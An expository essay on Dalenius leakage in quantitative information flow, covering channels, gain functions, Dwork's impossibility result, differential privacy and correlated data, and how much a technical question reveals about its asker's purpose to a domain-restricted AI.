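# Dalenius leakage and the purposes behind technical questions

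## How a system can reveal a secret it was never given

Dalenius leakage occurs when a system reveals a secret it never handles. The secret is connected to something the system does handle, so an observer who sees the output and knows of the connection can infer the secret. In March 2026 a young sailor on the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle recorded a 36-minute workout on the fitness app Strava and shared it publicly. According to The Indian Express' *How a French aircraft carrier’s location exposed after sailor posts jog*, which follows a report in Le Monde, anyone could use the run to locate the ship north-west of Cyprus, about 100 km off the Turkish coast. Strava had recorded the runner's position, which was also the ship's. The public already knew that the carrier had sailed, because France had announced its deployment on March 3, but the run revealed where it was. Satellite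 images taken shortly afterwards showed the vessel's outline in the same area.

Questions can reveal unstated information in the same way. People often pose a technical problem without saying what the solution is for, but some purposes lead to that problem often and others rarely. What a solver can learn about the asker from the problem alone matters for domain-restricted AI, among other things. This is a proposed kind of system that works only on technical subjects and has no models of human beings.

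Researchers study this kind of leak with tools from quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that measures how much an observer can learn about a secret from a system's output. Bordenabe and Smith, in *Correlated secrets in quantitative information flow*, call it Dalenius leakage, after Tore Dalenius, who wrote on disclosure from statistical databases. Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional security and collateral leakage*, call the same effect in computer programs collateral leakage. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved that no useful release of data can protect every such secret, so the remaining question in a given case is how large the leak is.

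### One small channel

A channel is a table that gives the probability of each possible output for each possible input. It has a row for each input and a column for each output, and every row sums to 1. The usual letters are X for the input, Y for the output and C for the table. Programs, medical tests and databases that answer queries all fit this description. If the input determines the output, each row has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else.

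The theory assumes that the observer knows the table. A textbook example in Gaboardi and Stoughton's course slides, *Quantitative Information Flow*, shows how strong this assumption is. A malicious program reads the medical record of a patient who lives in Florida and prints the state as "Florida" if the patient has diabetes and "FL" if not. A casual reader notices nothing wrong, but an observer who knows the table learns the diagnosis exactly as if the program had printed it, because the leak depends only on how inputs are linked to outputs, not on how the outputs are worded.

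The prior is the set of probabilities the observer assigns to the possible inputs before seeing any output. The posterior is those probabilities after seeing an output, so each output has its own posterior. Smith (2014), in *Connections between g-leakage and the Dalenius desideratum*, gives an example with three inputs and two outputs, which is small enough to follow by hand.

| Input | Prior | Channel, y1 | Channel, y2 | Joint, y1 | Joint, y2 | Posterior after y1 | Posterior after y2 |
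|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 4/9 | 2/7 |
| x2 | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 4/9 | 2/7 |
| x3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 1/9 | 3/7 |
| Sum | 1 | | | 9/16 | 7/16 | 1 | 1 |

We can compute the posteriors by applying Bayes' rule to the channel's table. First, we multiply each row of the channel by the prior probability of its input. For x1 this gives 3/8 × 2/3 = 1/4 and 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/8. The products form the joint table, whose entries are the probabilities that a given input and a given output occur together. Next, we add up each column to get the probability of each output, which is 9/16 for y1 and 7/16 for y2. Finally, we divide every entry in a column by the column's sum to get the posterior for that output.

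An observer who sees y2 should therefore raise the probability of x3 from 1/4 to 3/7, and one who sees y1 should lower it to 1/9. The inputs x1 and x2 have identical rows in the channel, so no output helps anyone tell them apart, and they remain equally likely.

### Measuring the leak

One way to measure how much the observer has gained is to count successful guesses. The vulnerability of a secret is the chance that an observer who guesses as well as possible names it in one try. Smith presents this as the best player's probability of winning each of two games. In the first, a secret is drawn at random from the prior and the player guesses at once. In the second, the player sees the channel's output before guessing.

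In the first game, the best player names x1 or x2 and wins with probability 3/8. In the second, a player who sees y1 still names x1 or x2 and wins with probability 4/9, while a player who sees y2 switches to x3 and wins with probability 3/7. Weighted by how often each output occurs, the overall chance of winning is 9/16 × 4/9 + 7/16 × 3/7 = 7/16. Adding the largest entry in each column of the joint table, 1/4 + 3/16, gives the same result more quickly. The leakage factor is the posterior vulnerability divided by the prior vulnerability, here 7/16 ÷ 3/8 = 7/6. Its base-2 logarithm is the leakage in bits, about 0.22. A leakage of one bit would mean that the output doubled the chance of a correct guess.

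Posterior vulnerability is an average over outputs, and a single output can be quite different from the average. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) discusses a program whose secret is 00, 10 or 11, with prior probabilities 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16. The program prints *a* if the secret is 00 and *b* otherwise. If it prints *b*, the observer learns for certain that the first digit is 1, yet the probability that the best guess is correct falls from 7/8 to 1/2. The average over both outputs still rises to 15/16, because *a* is the usual output and reveals the secret completely. Leakage is therefore only a factor of 15/14, but one run in eight rules out the secret the observer thought most likely. This matters to anyone who asks just one question, because a rare question can give a great deal away even when the average is low.

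Some authors measure leakage as a difference rather than a factor. Soares and colleagues define it as posterior minus prior vulnerability, which in Smith's example is 1/16. For a fixed prior, the two conventions always agree on which of two channels leaks more, but they can give very different impressions of size. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* describes a system that raises the chance of a correct guess from 2^−1000 to 2^−700. The factor is 2^300, yet the secret is still almost impossible to guess. Differences can mislead too. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 is the same difference as a rise from 0.4 to 0.7, though the first gives an almost hopeless guess a realistic chance of being right. Factors are the convention here, so it helps to look at the probabilities behind them as well.

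One-try guessing also covers only one thing an observer might want. A gain function assigns a value to each guess for each possible secret, and vulnerability becomes the observer's best expected gain. Ordinary vulnerability is the special case where a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduced gain functions for observers who benefit from guessing a nearby value, a part or a property of the secret, or who have several tries. The paper on additive and multiplicative leakage gives an example where the choice of gain function changes the measured leakage. An imperfect cancer test is positive for 90% of people with cancer and 7% of people without it, and one person in 125 has cancer. A positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 9%. "No cancer" is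 still the best single guess after either result, so the test leaks zero bits under one-try guessing. If a correct guess of "cancer" is instead worth 1 and a correct guess of "no cancer" only 1/124, as it might be for someone trying to find the rare cases, the leakage factor for the same test and population is 1.83, or about 0.87 bits.

All these figures depend on the prior, and whoever builds a system seldom knows what its observers already believe. Capacity is the most a channel can leak under any prior. For one-try guessing, it is the sum of the largest entries in each column of the channel. In Smith's example that gives 2/3 + 3/4 = 17/12, or about 0.50 bits, more than twice the 0.22 bits found under his prior. Alvim and colleagues note that the uniform prior always attains this maximum. In the example, if each input has probability 1/3, the chance of a correct guess rises from 1/3 to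 17/36, an increase by a factor of 17/12.

A channel that produces the same output for every input has a single column of ones, so the sum of the column maxima is 1 and the capacity is zero bits. If a channel passes its input on unchanged, every column contains a 1, and the sum equals the number of possible inputs. The cancer test lies between these extremes, with column maxima of 0.90 and 0.93 that sum to 1.83, the same factor that the altered gain function produced.

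### Secrets outside the channel

So far the secret has been the channel's own input, X. Now let Z be another secret that has no row or column in the channel. Z is correlated with X when learning the value of X changes the probabilities of Z. This is broader than the correlation coefficient of elementary statistics, because any dependence counts and the values need not be numbers.

Smith supposes that x1 and x2 are male and x3 is female. If Z is the person's sex, an observer who sees y2 raises the probability of "female" from 1/4 to 3/7, and one who sees y1 lowers it to 1/9, although sex appears nowhere in the channel. If Z were instead an unrelated fair coin toss, the probability of heads would stay at 1/2 after either output. The correlation can be looser than in this example, as long as the probabilities of the inputs depend on the value of Z.

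The observer must know about the correlation to exploit it. Someone who sees y2 without knowing which of the three people is female can conclude that x3 has become likelier, but nothing more. Bordenabe and colleagues give a more familiar example, a user with the same password for Facebook and Twitter. A program that handles only the Facebook password can then leak information about the Twitter password, but only to someone who knows that the passwords are the same. Similarly, a reader who did not know that the sailor served on the carrier would have seen the run only as a track in open water, with no ship's name attached.

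Alvim and colleagues point out that an observer who knows exactly how Z and X are correlated, but has seen no output, can guess Z no better than the prior on Z allows. The observer gains an advantage when the output arrives. The output can also come first, with the correlation discovered years later. They give the example of a person's favourite dish, which may be harmless to disclose today but may not stay so, because medical research keeps finding new links between diet and disease. A system's designer can list its inputs and outputs, but not all the correlations that people will one day discover.

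The analysis is tractable because the secret Z, the input X and the output Y form a chain, Z → X → Y. Z is correlated with X, the channel turns X into Y, and once X is fixed, the probabilities of Y do not depend on Z. In symbols, p(y | x, z) = p(y | x). In Smith's example, the person x3 produces y2 with probability 3/4, whatever else is true of that person. Y therefore reveals information about Z only through X, even if the arrows do not represent causes. This means the leak about Z can be computed by multiplying two tables, one for the correlation and one for the channel, into what the literature calls a cascade.

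For a technical problem, Z is the asker's purpose, X is the problem as posed, and Y is what the solver sees. The chain holds if the purpose affects what the solver sees only through the problem. An account name, the time of the request or an anxious covering note would open a second path from purpose to solver, so the analysis must count them as part of X. A solver who reads everything in X has a channel that passes its input on unchanged, which has the largest capacity of any channel on those inputs. How much the solver learns about the purpose then depends on how closely purposes and problems are related, and on how much of that relationship the solver knows.

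## Why no useful release can protect every correlated secret

Nobody can list every secret correlated with a system's input, so a designer might want one guarantee that covers them all. Under this guarantee, people who see the output would learn nothing about anyone that they could not have learned without it. Dwork proved in 2006 that no useful release can meet this standard. She attributed the standard to Dalenius, but he argued against it in the paper she cited.

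### What Dalenius wrote

Dalenius, who worked at Statistics Sweden, proposed a method in 1977 for controlling what published statistics reveal about individuals. In the passage that Smith quotes, he says a disclosure occurs when releasing statistics lets someone determine a value more accurately than they could without them. Any gain in accuracy counts, so any leakage above zero bits is a disclosure in his sense.

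Dalenius defined disclosure. In *Differential Privacy*, the 2006 paper that contains the impossibility proof, Dwork also credited him with the goal of eliminating it, so that people could learn nothing about an individual from a database that they could not learn without access to it. Smith calls a later version of Dwork's account "completely unfair to Dalenius", and the sentences he quotes from the 1977 paper support him. Dalenius thought it reasonable to begin by giving up on eliminating disclosure, because an agency might be able to do that only by eliminating its statistics. He therefore wrote of disclosure "control" and avoided the words "prevention" and "avoidance". He also asked for two measures, M for the amount of disclosure that comes with a release and B for the benefit of the statistics.

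The misattribution does not affect Dwork's proof, but it means that she refuted a position Dalenius had already rejected. His reason was much the same as hers, since her argument depends on useful statistics being informative.

### How the proof works

Dwork published the theorem alone, and Dwork and Naor developed it further in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (2010). The theorem covers both published tables and systems that answer queries, with or without added noise. The obstacle is auxiliary information, which is anything an observer knows from other sources, such as newspapers or medical studies.

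The theorem needs a definition of usefulness, because a blank page or a page of random digits protects everyone perfectly. Dwork and Naor call a release useful if it gives readers answers they could not have predicted to some questions about the data. They write these answers as a string of bits, w, and measure its unpredictability by its min-entropy, the negative base-2 logarithm of its vulnerability. A string that the best guesser names one time in 1,024 therefore has a min-entropy of 10 bits. The unpredictability must come from the data, not from random choices made by the release mechanism.

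The proof compares a reader, who sees the release, with an outsider, who does not. Both know in general what such databases look like, and both receive the same piece of auxiliary information, z. Someone who knows the database constructs z as follows:

1. Choose a secret y, written as a string of ℓ bits, that the release alone does not expose.
2. Work out w, the answers that readers will get from the release.
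3. Pick a random seed s, and use it to condense w into ℓ bits, r, that are almost perfectly random. A function that does this is called a randomness extractor.
4. Combine y and r bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. This operation is called exclusive or, written ⊕. The auxiliary information z consists of the seed s and the masked secret y ⊕ r.

The reader gets w from the release, uses it with s to compute r, and applies exclusive or again to recover y. The outsider has the masked secret but cannot compute the mask.

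A small example shows why neither part is enough. Suppose a hospital publishes its monthly patient admissions, and nobody can predict whether a month's count will be odd or even. Let r be two bits, one for January and one for February, with 0 for an even count and 1 for an odd one. The secret is Anna's blood group, coded as 00 for O, 01 for A, 10 for B and 11 for AB. The hospital admitted 412 patients in January and 387 in February, so r is 01. Anna's group is AB, so the masked secret is 11 ⊕ 01 = 10. Someone circulates a note with the digits 10 and an explanation of how to use them.

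| January count | February count | r | Anna's group, given the note 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 00 | B |
| even | odd | 01 | AB |
| odd | even | 10 | O |
| odd | odd | 11 | A |

The four possible values of r were equally likely, so the note had a 1/4 chance of containing the digits 10 whatever Anna's blood group is. Seeing those digits therefore leaves an outsider's beliefs about her blood group unchanged, even if the outsider began by thinking that group O was the most likely. The hospital's figures alone don't help either, because they have nothing to do with Anna, who may never have been a patient. But anyone who has both the note and the figures can work out her blood group with certainty.

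The note creates the correlation, which can be written as a channel matrix K that gives the probability of each input for each value of the secret. For someone who has read the note, each blood group goes with exactly one pair of odd or even counts, so every row of K has a single 1. The hospital cannot find this problem by checking its own table, because the same two bits could mask any two-bit secret about anyone.

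Real statistics can easily meet these conditions. Dwork and Naor require w to have a min-entropy of at least 3ℓ + 2 log₂(1/ε) bits, where ε measures how far the extracted bits may be from perfectly random. For a ten-bit secret (ℓ = 10) and ε = 1/1,024, the minimum is 50 bits. Eight independent counts, each equally likely to take any of a hundred values, have 53 bits of min-entropy. The reader's chance of naming the secret then exceeds the outsider's by at least 1 − (γ + μ + 0.002), where γ is the chance that the database has no secret of that length and μ is the best chance of finding one from the release without any auxiliary information. If a release protects secrets well in the ordinary sense, μ is small and the gap is close to 1.

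Adding noise to the release does not make the guarantee achievable. With noise, whoever writes the note cannot know which version of w the reader will see, and one wrong bit could change r completely. Dwork and Naor therefore use a fuzzy extractor, which adds an error-correcting string to the note so that everyone with a roughly correct w computes the same r. That string might itself reveal something about the data, so the note's writer runs the release mechanism in private and computes the string from that output. The mechanism's outputs are safe by assumption, so nothing computed from one of them can expose the secret.

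Encryption achieves something very like the standard that databases cannot meet. An eavesdropper who intercepts a well-encrypted message learns nothing about its contents that they could not have learned without it, a property called semantic security. Dwork attributes the difference to who must find the output useful. The recipient of a message has a key and the eavesdropper does not, so the ciphertext can inform the recipient without informing the eavesdropper. With a database, the legitimate user and the adversary are the same person, so any output that informs the user also informs the adversary.

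### Turing's height

Dwork's own illustration is simpler. Suppose a person's exact height is a secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. If the database gives that average as 66 inches, they can work out that Turing was 68 inches tall. (In the 2006 and 2010 papers, the person is Terry Gross, who is two inches shorter than the average.) Turing was not a Lithuanian woman and has no record in the data, so deleting records would not protect him.

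This example is more natural than a masked bit string, but it proves less. Anyone with a rough idea of how tall Lithuanian women are can estimate Turing's height from the remark alone, so the auxiliary information gives away more by itself than the theorem allows. The masked string gives away nothing by itself, but people do not normally circulate such notes. Dwork and Naor acknowledge this, writing that they show only the existence of "a single, arguably contrived, adversary". Their theorem rules out a guarantee against all auxiliary information. It leaves open how much a release gives away through correlations that people actually know about, though Smith notes that no correlation can make the leak exceed the channel's capacity.

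### What differential privacy promises instead

Dwork responded with differential privacy, which limits how much the presence of one person's record can change the output but does not limit what readers learn. A randomised mechanism is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. This factor is about 1.1 when ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε = 1. Mechanisms usually achieve this by adding noise, and a smaller ε requires more noise.

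In the database of heights, the definition protects a Lithuanian woman who contributes her measurements, because the noise hides her effect on the average. It does not protect Turing, whose record was never in the database. The condition holds trivially for him, but a reader who knows the remark can still work out his height to within the noise. Dwork and Naor acknowledge that a harmful disclosure can still occur. They assure participants only that their own data will not cause it and that staying out would not have prevented it. A woman who worries that an insurer will consult the database can take part knowing that her record will barely change her chance of getting cover.

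### The dispute over correlated records

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011) that removing my record may not hide much about me if other people's records are correlated with mine. Suppose a contagious disease infects either everyone or no one in a family of ten, and a survey publishes the number of infected people with ε = 0.5. Changing one record can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^0.5, about 1.6. But the ten records always change together, so the limit is e^5, about 148. A reader who knows how the disease spreads may therefore learn far more about one member than the factor of 1.6 suggests. Machanavajjhala's *Privacy of Correlated Data & Relaxations of Differential Privacy* (2012) summarises the general result that nobody can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without making assumptions about how the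 data arise and what the adversary knows.

In *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal tried such an attack on data from Gowalla, a social network for sharing locations. They used their knowledge of a user's social ties to infer that user's location from differentially private answers. They concluded that differential privacy assumes independent records, and proposed adding more noise when records depend on one another. They acknowledge that their method requires knowing the exact strength of the dependence.

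Frank McSherry, who devised differential privacy with Dwork, disputed the conclusion in the comments below their article. He wrote that the guarantee holds whether or not records are independent, because it was only ever a guarantee that no harm would come from a person's taking part, not that facts about that person would stay secret. Mittal answered that removing his genome from a database may not protect him if a close relative's is still there, and that engineers often apply differential privacy without realizing this. McSherry agreed about the relative, but doubted that a person has the right to suppress a relative's contribution to keep a shared genome secret.

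The two sides of the exchange could easily misunderstand each other. For example, Liu stated that an adversary who knows the dependence gains some information even at ε = 0. But at ε = 0 the output has the same distribution for every database, so nobody can learn anything from it. Whatever that adversary knows must have come from the dependence itself, before any release. A measure of leakage should exclude this prior knowledge, as comparing the posterior with the prior does.

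Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, trace the wider disagreement to the difference between causation and association. In their example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect Byron's, so both records contain information about her. Differential privacy guarantees, without assuming that the records are independent, that altering only the record Ada submits would change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. Altering Ada's actual genes before Byron's birth might change both records, so the limit would be e^(2ε). A reader who only observes the output can use everything that links the two records to Ada. Tschantz and colleagues connect this with McSherry's distinction between secrets from you, which you supply as data and which differential privacy protects, and secrets about you,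 which may be outside your control.

Researchers disagreed not about the mathematics but about whether an accurate inference about a person breaches their privacy when it does not depend on their data. They argued over this publicly when the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. A team led by Kenny tested predictions of ethnicity from name and address on about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. Predictions that used the differentially private data were as accurate as those that used the 2010 census data, and the team concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

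Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that the system should produce this result. Medical studies show that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that Mr. S smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk. The studies did not violate his privacy, since researchers established the link before he was born. The census prediction uses name and address in the same way that the cancer prediction uses smoking, and a person who moves across the country may get a different prediction. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* makes a similar point about a cruder method, which guesses that every resident belongs to the majority race of their census block. In a block where 90 of 100 residents belong to one group, the guess is right for 90 of them, including any who never filled in the form.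 The note calls this a "non-attack" because the Bureau intends readers to be able to infer each block's majority.

I find no gap in this reply as a defence of the Census Bureau, which had to protect people's responses, but the inferences about Mr. S and the voters are just as accurate.

The same reasoning is behind a common objection to measuring disclosure, as Dalenius leakage does, by comparing an observer's beliefs before and after a release. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) calls this comparison problematic because it counts all learning as a violation, including learning that smoking causes cancer.

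Attempts to build correlations into the definition of privacy have also had problems. Under one proposal, a mechanism is private if a simulator without a person's record can produce nearly the same output. The thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes how this definition fails when records are strongly correlated. If every record has an exact duplicate, the simulator can restore the missing record from its copy, so a mechanism that publishes the entire database counts as private.

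### Measurements on correlated attributes

Correlations also link different facts about the same person. In *The Hidden Cost of Correlation*, Jayawardana, Ulukus and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting leakage under local differential privacy, in which people add noise to their own answers before sending them. Here the channel C is the noise, and K links the secret attribute to the reported one. They compute the probability of each noisy answer for each value of the secret, which amounts to multiplying K by C. Their measure of leakage is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between two such probabilities for the same answer.

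They applied this to four datasets: over 200,000 face images, 70,000 heart patients' records, an income survey and Australian social services data. With ε = 1, the leakage between two attributes could have been as high as 1, but most values in all four datasets were close to zero. The exceptions followed familiar patterns. In the face images, having a beard revealed more about a person's sex than wearing a necklace did, and smiling revealed almost nothing. The leakage from necklaces stopped growing at about 2.4 once ε passed 6. By then the noise hardly matters and K alone sets the limit, which means that one of the two answers, necklace or no necklace, is about 11 times as likely for one sex as for the other.

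The leak can also differ by direction. In the heart data, a noisy report of heart disease leaked 0.34 about cholesterol, while a noisy report of cholesterol leaked 0.18 about heart disease. A correlation coefficient cannot capture this difference because it is the same in both directions. Jayawardana and colleagues show that the leak can reach its maximum even when the correlation is weak. Suppose 1% of one group and 0.01% of another give a certain answer. The overall correlation is slight because almost nobody gives that answer, but giving it multiplies the odds that a person belongs to the first group by 100.

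These calculations assume that K is known. Jayawardana, Ulukus and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency Triad*, consider a survey of household income that estimates the correlations in five US states and then uses them for other states. If the other states differ, the estimate may be too low and the survey may add too little noise. They allow each entry of K to be wrong by a set margin, for example 10%. Finding the exact worst case can take time that grows exponentially with the number of possible answers, so they summarise the correlation in three numbers and use these to compute an upper bound on the leak almost instantly. This bound may exceed the true leak.

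### When the concern is what the observer learns

Differential privacy addresses whether participants will be worse off for contributing their records, not whether someone who poses a technical problem can keep its purpose private. The solver may know from many earlier questions which purposes usually lead to which problems. If the solver learned this in a differentially private way, the earlier askers are well protected, but the present asker is not, because the solver applies the general pattern to the problem that the asker has just handed over. In the smoking example, the pattern corresponds to the medical study, and posing the problem corresponds to telling the solver that Mr. S smokes.

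Withholding the problem would protect the asker's purpose completely but leave the problem unsolved. Local differential privacy offers a compromise. Jayawardana and colleagues prove that the leak about a correlated attribute never exceeds the ε applied to the reported one, so enough noise on the problem would protect every purpose behind it. But that much noise would usually keep the true problem from reaching the solver. Suppose there are 1,000 possible problems, and the asker sends either the true one or, with some probability, one of the others at random. With ε = 1, the solver receives the true problem about once in 370 attempts. For it to arrive half the time, the asker must be 999 times as likely to send it as any particular alternative, which corresponds to an ε of about 6.9. Noise works for surveys because errors average out over many people, but the solver here has only one problem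 to work from.

The objection to comparing beliefs before and after a release is also unconvincing here. A census bureau has good reason not to count general knowledge as a breach, since its job is to produce such knowledge. But when the question is what a domain-restricted AI could infer about its users, an inference from general knowledge matters as much as any other. Dalenius's two measures suit this case better than a guarantee does. M is how much the problem reveals about its purpose, and B is what the solution is worth, so the asker can weigh one against the other before deciding what to send.

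## Calculating the leak, for fixed data and for data that changes

To weigh a leak against the value of a solution, the asker needs to quantify the leak. If the secret is the channel's input X, the asker can do this with the prior and the table C. For a correlated secret Z, the asker also needs the correlation matrix K, which links Z to X. Two calculations combine K with C, and they always give the same result.

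### Two ways to compute the same leak

One calculation treats Z and X as one secret. Alvim and colleagues extend C to a channel C* whose inputs are pairs (z, x). The output of C* depends only on x, so every pair that contains x has the same row in C* that x has in C. The observer cares only about z, so the gain function rewards a correct guess of z, whatever x is. The leakage of C* under this gain function is the leakage about Z.

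The other calculation uses the cascade KC, the matrix product of K and C. Its entry for a value z and an output y is

(KC)(z, y) = Σₓ K(z, x) · C(x, y).

For each input that z can go with, we multiply the probability of that input given z by the probability that it produces y, and add up the products. The result is an ordinary channel from Z to Y, so with a prior on Z we can compute its leakage in the usual way.

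This example uses Smith's three people again, but now each is equally likely. Since x1 and x2 are male and x3 is female, the prior probability of "male" is 2/3. A man is equally likely to be x1 or x2, so the male row of K is 1/2, 1/2, 0 and the female row is 0, 0, 1. Multiplying K by the two-output channel from the earlier example gives the following table.

| Z | Prior | KC, y1 | KC, y2 | Joint, y1 | Joint, y2 |
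|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| male | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| female | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/4 |

The best guess is "male" after y1 and "female" after y2. It is right with probability 4/9 + 1/4 = 25/36, compared with 24/36 before any output.

C* gives the same figure. Only the pairs (male, x1), (male, x2) and (female, x3) can occur, each with probability 1/3. The probability that x1 occurs together with y1 is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, as it is for x2. An observer who sees y1 and guesses "male" is right in both cases, so the probability of seeing y1 and guessing correctly is 2/9 + 2/9 = 4/9.

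Smith remarks in his slides that the two calculations agree "a bit mysteriously, to me". They agree because both add up the same products, p(z) · K(z, x) · C(x, y), over all the inputs x. The cascade adds over the inputs first and then multiplies by p(z), while the calculation with C* multiplies first and adds when the gain function groups the pairs that share a z. Both also rely on the chain Z → X → Y. If Z could affect the output other than through X, C* would need different rows for pairs with the same x, and multiplying K by C would give the wrong answer.

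In practice the cascade is much smaller. With 100 possible values of Z and 10,000 possible inputs, C* has a million rows and KC has 100.

Bordenabe and colleagues prove that one can also keep C the same and change only the gain function. At each input x, a guess about Z is then worth its average value over the values of Z that can occur with x. The guess "male" is worth 1 at x1 and x2 and 0 at x3. If x1 were male with probability only 0.9, the guess would be worth 0.9 there. Any leak about Z is therefore also a leak about X, measured by its value to someone with a particular use for it.

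### A channel that leaks less can leak more

Smith compares the two-output channel with one that has three outputs.

| Input | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (male) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x2 (male) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x3 (female) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each output of the three-output channel rules out one person and leaves the other two equally likely, so an observer can name the person half the time. With the two-output channel, the observer guesses correctly only 17 times in 36. Smith adds that under one-try guessing, the two-output channel never leaks more about the person than the three-output one, for any prior. A designer choosing between them on these grounds would pick the two-output channel.

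If the observer wants to know the person's sex instead, the order reverses.

| What the observer guesses | Before any output | Three-output channel | Two-output channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 1/3 | 1/2 | 17/36 |
| The person's sex | 2/3 | 2/3 | 25/36 |

The three-output channel reveals a lot about which person it is, but it doesn't improve a guess about their sex. After y1 the person is certainly male, but "male" was already the best guess. After y2 or y3 the two sexes are equally likely, so switching to "female" gains nothing. The two-output channel cannot distinguish between the two men, but it helps distinguish them from the woman. After its output y2, "female" has a probability of 9/17, so switching to "female" makes the guess slightly more likely to be right.

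The difference is small, a factor of 25/24 or about 0.06 bits, and it depends on the prior. Suppose the woman has probability 1/2 and each man 1/4. The three-output channel then raises the chance of guessing the sex from 1/2 to 3/4, while the two-output channel raises it only to 17/24, so the three-output channel leaks more about sex, as it does about its input. Even in the case where the three-output channel does not improve the chance of guessing correctly, it makes the observer certain of the sex one time in three. The example shows that a channel that leaks less about its input can leak more about a correlated secret, so ranking channels by the first kind of leak does not reliably rank them by the second. It does not show that the two-output channel is worse for secrets about sex in general.

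A stricter test gives a reliable ranking. Channel A never leaks more than channel B, for any prior and any gain function, exactly when A = BR for some channel R. The equation means that someone could produce A's output by processing B's output, without looking at the input again. Smith credits the statistician David Blackwell with proving the equivalence in the early 1950s. If A = BR, then KA = (KB)R for every correlation K, so the ranking also holds for every correlated secret.

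Smith's pair fails the test. Let A be the two-output channel and B the three-output one, and let r1, r2 and r3 be the probabilities with which R would turn B's three outputs into A's first output. Matching the rows requires r1 + r2 = 4/3, r1 + r3 = 4/3 and r2 + r3 = 1/2. The only solution has r1 = 13/12, which is greater than 1 and so cannot be a probability.

### Odd gain functions and hidden secrets

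Requiring a channel to be safer under every gain function may seem excessive. In another of Smith's examples, the ranking of two channels reverses only under a gain function with payoffs such as 153/296 and 63/296. With a uniform prior, that function gives the observer an expected gain of about 0.412 through one channel and 0.410 through the other. Smith asks why anyone should care about "such weird gain functions".

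His answer is that every gain function can stand for a correlated secret. Multiplying each payoff by the prior probability of the input it applies to, then rescaling the table so that its entries sum to 1, gives a joint distribution of the inputs and a new secret, whose values are the observer's possible guesses. The leakage under the gain function equals the one-try leakage about this new secret.

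In the cancer test described earlier, one person in 125 had the disease, and the altered gain function assigned 1 to a correct guess of "cancer" and 1/124 to a correct guess of "no cancer". Multiplying each gain by the probability of its outcome gives 1 × 1/125 and 1/124 × 124/125. Both equal 1/125, so after rescaling each becomes 1/2. These gains therefore have the same effect as plain guessing in a population where half the people have cancer. In that population, the test raises the chance of a correct guess from 0.5 to 0.915, again a factor of 1.83.

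Bordenabe and Smith proved that worrying about plain one-try guessing under every possible correlation is equivalent to worrying about every possible gain function. A designer who wants to allow for undiscovered correlations therefore cannot dismiss a gain function for being strange.

### Passwords that change

A channel reads its input without changing it. Most programs also overwrite their data, so an observer might want to learn either the old values or the new ones. Bordenabe and colleagues explore this with two users, Lax and Strict, who both have to change their passwords.

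Suppose a password is a single letter, A, B or C, and all three are equally likely at first. Lax picks a new password at random from all three letters and may get the old one again. Strict picks at random between the two letters that are not the old password. Later, an onlooker who knows which rule each user follows watches each of them log in and learns one letter that the user did not type. This letter is equally likely to be either of the two wrong ones.

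Both rules give the same result for the new password. Before the glimpse, it is equally likely to be any of the three letters. The glimpse eliminates one letter, so the onlooker's chance of guessing the new password rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

Lax's new password did not depend on his old one, so the onlooker's chance of guessing the old one stays at 1/3. Suppose the onlooker sees Strict try A and fail. If Strict's old password was A, he must have moved to B or C, and either way the chance of seeing A fail was 1/2. If his old password was B, he moved to A or C, and the onlooker could see A fail only if he moved to C. The chance of that was 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and it is the same if his old password was C. The onlooker's best guess for the old password is therefore A, the letter already ruled out as the new one, with probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 each for B and C.

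This matters if Strict still uses his old password somewhere else. Suppose he is the user from the earlier example, who used one password for Facebook and Twitter, and he has changed only the Facebook one. The onlooker can now guess his Twitter password half the time. Lax's Twitter account is no more exposed than before. Bordenabe and colleagues remark that many IT departments may impose Strict's rule.

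This gives those departments little reason to drop it, because the effect almost vanishes as the number of possible passwords grows. With n equally likely passwords, the same glimpse raises the chance of guessing Strict's old password from 1/n to 1/(n − 1), or from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,999 for a four-digit PIN. The example still shows that analyzing the new password alone can miss a leak completely.

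### From a program to a channel

To calculate such leaks for longer programs, Bordenabe and colleagues use hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model describes something whose state nobody can see directly, but which changes at random and gives off signals as it does so. Here the state is the current value of the program's data. Each step of the program has two parts:

- A channel C gives the probability of each observation y when the current state is x.
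- A Markov matrix M gives the probability that the state changes from x to x′.

Within a step, the observation y and the new state x′ are independent once x is fixed, so the probability of getting both is C(x, y) · M(x, x′). A step that only leaks has an M that leaves the state unchanged, and a step that only updates has a C with a single output. To combine two steps, we multiply their probabilities and sum over every state the program might have been in between them.

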